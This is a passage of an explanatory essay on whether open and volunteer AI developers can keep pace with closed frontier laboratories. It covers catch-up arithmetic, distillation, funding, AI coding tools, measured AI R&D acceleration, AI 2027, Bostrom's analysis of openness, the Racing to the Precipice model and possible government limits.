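| 3 times | 4.6 years |
| 10 times | 2.6 years |
| 50 times | 1.6 years |

These times are calculated on the assumption that both developers start with equally good methods and that Grok 4 remains the target, as DeepMind's chess program did for Leela's volunteers.

Most laboratories keep going. If the laboratory's compute grows *g*-fold a year and both sides share the same methods, *a* helps them equally and drops out of the calculation. The follower draws level when *F* × *b*ᵗ = *C* × *g*ᵗ:

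*t* = ln(*C*/*F*) / ln(*b*/*g*)

If the leader's compute grows 5-fold a year (*g* = 5), whether and when the follower catches up depends on *b*, the yearly growth in the follower's compute. Pooled runs grew about 20-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, and at that rate the follower would catch up in five years. On a constant budget, *b* is 1.49, so the follower never catches up and the gap in compute widens 3.4-fold a year. If *b* equals *g*, the gap stays the same.

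But a company that always has less compute than the leader can stay a constant number of months behind. Suppose it has an eleventh of the leader's compute, roughly Moonshot's position with Kimi K2.5, and each year both compute budgets grow fivefold and methods improve tenfold. By the first formula, the company matches each of the leader's models after ln(11) / ln(50) years, or a little over seven months, but never gets ahead. This is close to the lag of three to seven months that researchers have measured for open-weight models.

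### Private methods and distillation

Laboratories don't share all their methods. If a laboratory's methods improve tenfold a year and outsiders learn enough for only a threefold improvement, a follower's compute has to grow almost 17-fold a year to keep the gap constant. Even if it grows 20-fold a year, catching up takes 38 years instead of five.

Some shared methods also help small teams less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. In its experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP,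 so applying the result to frontier models means extrapolating very far.

Distillation helps the follower catch up. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of its training compute. A reduction that large would cut the 4.6 years in the table to 2.3. That estimate is generous, because the chatbots of 2023 reproduced ChatGPT's style much more easily than its knowledge. Some estimates of *a* already include distillation, so adding its effect to a high value of *a* would count it twice.

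A follower may also save on experiments, because it can see which ideas worked. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their research computing on final training runs. MiniMax's share was 22.6%, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, but Z.ai's was 12.3%. They called the evidence inconclusive because it covered only three companies and had wide margins of error.

The earlier cases suggest that followers differ greatly in how much they benefit. Covenant-72B roughly matched a Meta model that was 32 months older with 57% as much compute, which implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.2 a year. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months with an eleventh of the compute, which implies a factor of more than 120 a year. GPT-5's compute is uncertain, and Covenant AI probably lost some efficiency by pooling, but the difference is too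 large for a single value of *a* to describe both cases. Moonshot's experienced staff, more efficient design and access to closed models whose answers it could have trained on probably mattered as much as its larger budget.

### Paid and unpaid work

Unpaid contributors write much of the software behind AI, but successful projects rarely depend on them alone. *Public-private funding models in open source software development* (2024) examines scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. David Cournapeau started it in 2007 during Google Summer of Code, a programme for newcomers to open source, but the project then went dormant. Inria, a French public research institute, backed a relaunch that led to the first public release in 2010, and has paid salaries and provided offices since.

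By November 2023 scikit-learn had 2,752 contributors. Companies can join its consortium for €30,000 to €100,000 a year, which gives them varying involvement in its committees. In 2021 the French government announced a €32 million grant. EleutherAI and OpenClaw also eventually hired staff.

Companies supply much of the labour too. In *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne (2025) partly credits commercial activity for the growth of open-source AI. He studied rival companies working together on frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, as well as 43 AI programs that developers had donated to the Linux Foundation.

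Salaries affect pace partly because they make somebody responsible for finishing the work. The leader of one of BLOOM's working groups told Huang that progress was slow because the project relied mostly on people who contributed when they could, and nobody felt that they owned it. The organisers could not make anyone meet a deadline, so they did much of the work themselves.

Commercial laboratories also hire volunteers who learned their skills on open projects. This happened to EleutherAI, and a member told Huang that even as a nonprofit the group could not match industry salaries. When volunteers leave, the project keeps its code and data but loses much of the judgement it needs for the next training run.

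### What AI coding tools do for volunteers

AI tools that write code could make up for a shortage of programmers. The best evidence on open-source developers comes from two METR trials in which developers worked on their own projects. They listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

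The second trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both results are also consistent with no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not time people accurately when they ran several agents at once. It thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but the trial can't reliably measure by how much.

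Epoch AI examined 41 core contributors to Codex, a coding agent whose code OpenAI publishes, and had language models estimate how long each change would have taken without AI. The estimates suggest that on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors did work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as upper limits because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

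Volunteers can buy the same coding agents as a laboratory, but the laboratory can run far more of them. The value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Volunteers mainly contributed their time, and a company can now buy something similar by the hour. AI may therefore make volunteers faster but still leave them further behind the laboratories.

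AI also gives maintainers more to check. Anyone can now generate a plausible bug report or code change in minutes, but someone who knows the project still has to check whether it is right. More than half of the security reports sent to OpenClaw were invalid, though AI may not have written all of them.

### The closure of decomp.dev's leaderboard

Volunteers who decompile old video games were unusually well placed to use AI, because a computer can check every attempt by testing whether their source code compiles to exactly the same machine code as the original game. Willison describes a hobbyist whose work on a Nintendo 64 game went much faster after he switched to Claude Opus 4.5 and a coding agent. The evidence was a progress chart on decomp.dev, a site that tracks such projects.

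In October 2026 Street announced the end of the site's public index and leaderboard. Street wrote that AI could speed up decompilation significantly with human guidance and code review, but that the community had broken down. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* reports that people were copying unfinished projects and using AI to "finish" them, sometimes against the original developers' wishes. Others used the volunteers' work to rush out barely functional PC versions. Some projects welcomed AI but did not want contributions that people had made no effort to check, according to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing*.

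An exact test protected Stockfish from bad contributions because only the program's playing strength mattered. People who decompile games also want code that others can read and learn from, ideally code that the original programmers might have written. Unguided AI could pass the test with code that nobody would have written by hand, and every pass raised a project's percentage on the leaderboard, a result Street called "a hollow numbers game".

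Street did not ban AI-assisted projects. According to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*, the projects' standards varied too much for a simple rule, and Street did not think one hobbyist should have to decide which were good enough.

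## Who is likely to reach advanced AI first

AI tools help volunteers, but the laboratories that build the tools use them on a much larger scale. Many forecasters expect a few closed laboratories to reach AGI first and then extend their lead. Others expect open developers to stay close enough that the lead matters little, and some hope that an open, decentralised project will get there first.

### Aschenbrenner and AI 2027

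Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* that open models were about to fall behind because nearly all progress in methods was happening inside the big laboratories, and "the leading labs have stopped publishing their advances". He therefore expected gaps to widen between laboratories, between countries, and between closed and open models. He also thought the US government would take over much of the effort by 2027 or 2028, so the winner in his forecast might be a state project.

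The laboratories have kept their methods secret, as he predicted, but open-weight models have stayed only a few months behind on most measures because outsiders worked out the main ideas for themselves or learned from the closed models' answers. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1-preview, its first reasoning model, but open developers matched it in 8.5 months.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives closed laboratories a further advantage. A fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself and uses them for AI research. They make its algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and 50 times faster by September 2027. Open developers play no part in the race, and OpenBrain's closest rival, a Chinese company, keeps up partly by stealing the weights of one of these models.

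### How a model speeds up the next one

The feedback loop in *AI 2027* starts when a laboratory's staff use its best model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. They find improvements sooner, so the next model is better and helps them more. The loop speeds up if each new model saves more work than the next improvement requires, and it fades if the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the models improve.

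The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and thought AI assistance probably accounted for most of the current speed-up. They saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress over the next 12 months.

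The "twice as fast" estimate is less certain than it sounds. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the test scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

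The removal supports Aschenbrenner's argument. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from this relation:

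effective compute = compute multiplier × training compute

The compute multiplier measures how much more each unit of computing achieves with better methods. If methods and computing each accounted for half of past progress, and computing keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress (½ + ½ × 3 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

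Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. In the simple model that Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If the computing power for experiments stays the same, finding improvements three times as fast therefore takes nine times the labour. The full range is four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies the researchers' labour by about ten.

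Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated their own gain at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. These estimates came from interviews and informal polls, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Kwa (2026) used the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged to estimate how much coding agents increase a researcher's output. Kwa is a METR researcher but was giving a personal view, and some colleagues disagree with it. The staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, then under all of Kwa's models, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output.

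Cotra's formula also suggests why the loop favours rich laboratories. A team with equally good AI researchers but a hundredth of the experiment compute would make discoveries at a tenth of the rate.

Anthropic's speed-up may have a more ordinary explanation, however. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, commenting on METR's report, observed that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's rate did not change until late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. Each company had sped up once, and the industry as a whole was not moving four times as fast.

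Open developers can copy a new training method, as they did with reasoning, and then the gap stops growing. They would find it much harder to copy a loop that depends on unreleased models and huge numbers of chips. The public evidence does not settle which explanation is right, and METR itself thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published how well 13 of its base models predict text from its own codebase. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as predictions improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

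OpenAI links these numbers to abilities. GPT-4 was at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The company expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 takes five to six months at the 2026 rate, but would have taken more than three years at the earlier rate.

OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) makes a similar case from public information. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, much of the steep fall came from a backlog of research, and the pace should slow once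 that backlog is used up. But OpenAI also thinks AI could produce many pretraining discoveries in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics.

The record may also help explain why open models kept up for so long. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from reasoning and other later training, which costs less to imitate. If pretraining is again driving progress, open developers will have to match commercial labs at the stage they find most expensive.

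OpenAI and Anthropic both have stronger models than the public can use. Thezvi notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic trained three models for internal use, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer does not sell, so the developer can use it for research for months before a follower learns anything from it.

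Some evidence suggests that AGI is further off than all this implies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Real tasks are messier than test questions, and the length of tasks that AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* projected. A slower pace would give open developers more time without increasing their supply of chips.

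### Whether a few months matter

Soon after *AI 2027* appeared, the essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”…* criticised it for mentioning open source only once, as something activists talk about. The essay's main objection was that the scenario, which runs to 2030, never mentions when open models would gain the dangerous abilities of closed ones. In the scenario, a closed model can produce plans for a "mirror life" organism that might destroy the biosphere in February 2028. If open models are a year behind, anyone could get the same plans in February 2029. The essay also argued that slowing down the leading laboratories might make matters worse, because open models would spread for longer before anybody had a superintelligence to defend against their misuse.

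Kokotajlo replied that the team had thought a little about open models but had very limited space. He accepted that a minor laboratory might release the equivalent of a February 2027 model in 2028. By then, he expected superintelligent systems working for governments and companies to detect most terrorists who tried to use it, and to limit the damage from any who succeeded. He said he was not confident about this. Another reply went further, arguing that anyone a year behind would be irrelevant if AI is improving itself rapidly.

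The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress. If progress stays near its present rate, a six-month-old model remains useful and dangerous. If progress becomes many times faster, a lag that looks short today could be long enough for the leader to gain a decisive advantage.

Suppose open developers are four months behind a leader progressing at the same rate, and the leader then doubles its pace while they do not. A year later they are eight months behind, and the gap in ability equals 16 months of progress at the old rate. The gap has not yet widened so clearly. In December 2026, more than a year after Anthropic's acceleration began, the best Chinese open-weight models were four to six months behind, by Nathan Lambert's estimate on the Interconnects podcast, and American ones had usually been eight to nine months behind. Open developers have probably sped up too,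 since they can buy many of the same coding tools.

In Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, Lambert expects Anthropic, OpenAI and perhaps Google to keep the best models, but he gives economic reasons for thinking their lead will matter less than its size suggests. These companies combine the model, the software around it and the machines that run it, and professionals will pay a high price for even a small improvement. He would pay $2,000 a month himself. But many businesses only need a model that is good enough for one task. Once an open model is good enough, they can adapt it cheaply and have little reason to replace it. He thinks open developers will eventually stop trying to match the leaders' test scores and serve this market, which he expects to be worth more in total than OpenAI and Anthropic.

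He also calls it "overblown" to say that self-improving AI will give closed laboratories an unassailable advantage, mainly because new products, such as agents that work in the background, can also run on open models. This is a good reason to think open models will continue to sell. It is weak as an argument about research, because a business that is happy with a cheap model does not help an open developer train a better one. He also made the argument months before METR's assessment.

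In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert describes open developers as being in "perpetual catch-up" and does not predict that they will reach advanced AI first. They may even depend on the leaders. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the accusations of distillation are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Developers who depend on the leaders in this way can stay close behind them but have no way to overtake them.

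### How an open project could win

Ben Goertzel, who based his 2016 case for openness on a comparison with Linux, still hopes for a different outcome. According to Chace's *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Goertzel thinks a movement like the ones behind Linux and the internet should control superintelligence in a decentralised and democratic way. He also thinks language models don't understand themselves or other people well enough, and wants to combine neural networks with logical reasoning and programs that evolve.

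In June 2026 the Sentient Foundation, a nonprofit, announced a $42 million programme of grants and investments for open-source AGI, according to The Next Web's *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders* (2026). Its venture director, Sachi Kamiya, accused a few companies of trying to become "the OPEC of intelligence". Teams can qualify by keeping one critical part of their work open, so some recipients may look more like ordinary start-ups than volunteer projects.

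The sum is well above the $25 million that Goertzel sought for OpenCog in 2010, but it would cover only about nine hours of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. An open project with a budget of this size would therefore need an approach that takes far less computing than today's, which is possible in principle. Someone replying to the critic of *AI 2027* pointed out that researchers had given a small model strong mathematical reasoning for about $4,500, and worried that a single good paper might show how to turn a mid-sized model into a weak AGI.

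But an open project would publish such a discovery, or at least develop it in public, and the large laboratories could then apply it with thousands of times as much computing power. The open project would get there first only if extra computing power added little, if the laboratories dismissed the idea until it was too late, or if something held them back. The laboratories might dismiss Goertzel's approach for that long, since few others are working on it, but after more than 25 years it has not produced a system that competes with language models.

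The alternative is to gather as much computing power as a laboratory has, and pooled projects are still far from that. Sponsors can also change their minds. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) called Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive a major setback for American open models, although Nvidia still has financial reasons to support them.

A pause at the frontier would help open developers most. Volunteers, for example, matched AlphaZero because DeepMind had stopped improving it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown of frontier development. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If those companies slowed down and open developers did not, the gap between them would shrink.

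### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether open development would make the arrival of advanced AI go better. He considered openness about code, research, data, safety methods, abilities and goals separately, because each has different effects.

He expected openness about code and research to speed up progress. When discoveries are shared, others can use them at almost no cost, and fewer teams waste effort repeating them. A company that cannot keep its discoveries to itself has less reason to pay for research, but he thought the gains from sharing would probably outweigh this. In the short term he considered faster progress mostly good, because more people would get useful technology sooner.

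He was concerned about the period just before advanced AI arrives. Suppose one laboratory is a year ahead and finds that making its system safe will take six months. It can pause for that work and still finish first. But if it has published everything, its rivals may be only a month behind, and it cannot pause for six months without losing. Openness would therefore make it more likely that the winner is a team that skipped any precaution that would slow it down or reduce its system's performance.

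The same effect makes it harder for one group to monopolise the technology, which Bostrom counted in favour of openness. If everyone had the same software, though, whoever owned the most hardware would have an advantage. He saw fewer drawbacks in being open about goals and in sharing safety methods, since sharing those methods makes it easier for every team to be careful.

Chatham House, a British research institute, drew a more favourable lesson in a 2024 essay on open-source AI. The institute treats concentrated power as a fundamental risk of AI and argues that safety debates tend to ignore it. Bostrom does not say in his analysis which danger is greater. Readers who mainly fear an accident will want the leader to have extra time, while those who distrust the leader will want competitors close behind.

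### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman put the worry about rushed safety into mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be. The model has these variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. A larger *μ* makes skill more important compared with cutting corners.
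- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so more precautions (a higher *s*) slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

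The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. Suppose everybody knows everybody's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can draw level only by choosing *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile for the runner-up if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, its expected payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore be more careful only until the two are equal:

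*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, so *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

Take a leader with capability 0.9, a runner-up with 0.7 and enmity of 0.5. The leader chooses 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Small changes in the lead or the enmity have large effects:

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
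| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Sharing methods would move the teams from the first row to the second. It could also bring in more teams, which usually narrows the gap between the best two.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the danger. If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), again up to 1. The formulas give these average chances of disaster when *μ* is 1 and *e* is 0.5:

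| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% |

A team that doesn't know its position in the race can't tell whether taking less care would decide who wins. When every team can see that the race is close, the leader knows exactly how much care it can take without being overtaken, and that amount is small.

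These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or capability on such scales. The model also makes simplifying assumptions that could change the result. It assumes that the first team to finish takes everything, which is wrong if AI improves gradually and others soon catch up. It assumes that precautions always slow development, though training on human ratings, which began partly as safety research, also made chatbots more useful. In the model, every team knows the true risk. Real developers disagree about it, and a team that wrongly thinks the risk is small will take fewer precautions than the model predicts. The model also counts only the danger from the winner, so it omits the misuse of an open model by others after the race.

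Teams in the model also cannot make agreements. OpenAI published its perplexity figures to encourage laboratories to accept common limits. In the model, figures that reveal a close race could make the race more dangerous, but real laboratories would need similar figures to check that rivals were keeping their promises.

### What governments could change

Limits on releasing weights would directly affect open developers. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes releasing weights in tiers, with wider access only after a developer has shown that a model is safe enough. Its survey of the rules in July 2025 found no common standard. The EU had a voluntary code that encouraged testing before release, the United States had no enforceable rules for open weights, and one company could freely publish a model that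 another considered too dangerous.

Clark's newsletter lists stricter options, including restricting the release of powerful open weights, protecting laboratories' methods from theft, and tying models to particular hardware. After Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, some people argued that an open version would let attackers exploit systems before anyone had secured them. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Lambert, 2026) opposes broad restrictions, arguing that they could leave defenders less prepared.

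Such limits would probably not change who comes first, since the leading developers already keep their models closed. They could lengthen the lead, which in the race model allows the leader to be more careful but does not ensure that it will be. Chatham House warns that licensing developers could also concentrate the industry further. And because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, a limit that applied only in America or Europe would leave most of those models available.

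Export controls on chips affect Chinese developers. If every developer's compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve tenfold a year, the catch-up formula implies that halving a follower's compute adds about two months to its lag, and cutting it to a tenth adds about seven. A control that also slows the yearly growth of the follower's compute has a larger effect, because the gap then keeps widening. However, controls may push Chinese developers towards domestically made chips, and they do not slow the American leaders.

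Public computing could bring a new kind of competitor near the frontier. Chatham House considers public research institutes and supercomputing centres among the few bodies that can compete with the AI giants, and BLOOM showed that a public machine can train a model the size of GPT-3. A training run the size of Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would occupy roughly 145,000 H100 chips for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed. That is about a twelfth of the computing power OpenAI was using by the end of 2025. A large government could afford this, but it would have to keep increasing the budget to stay near the frontier. It would also have to decide whether to publish the result, and a state that paid for the most capable model in the world might well keep the weights secret, as Aschenbrenner expected.
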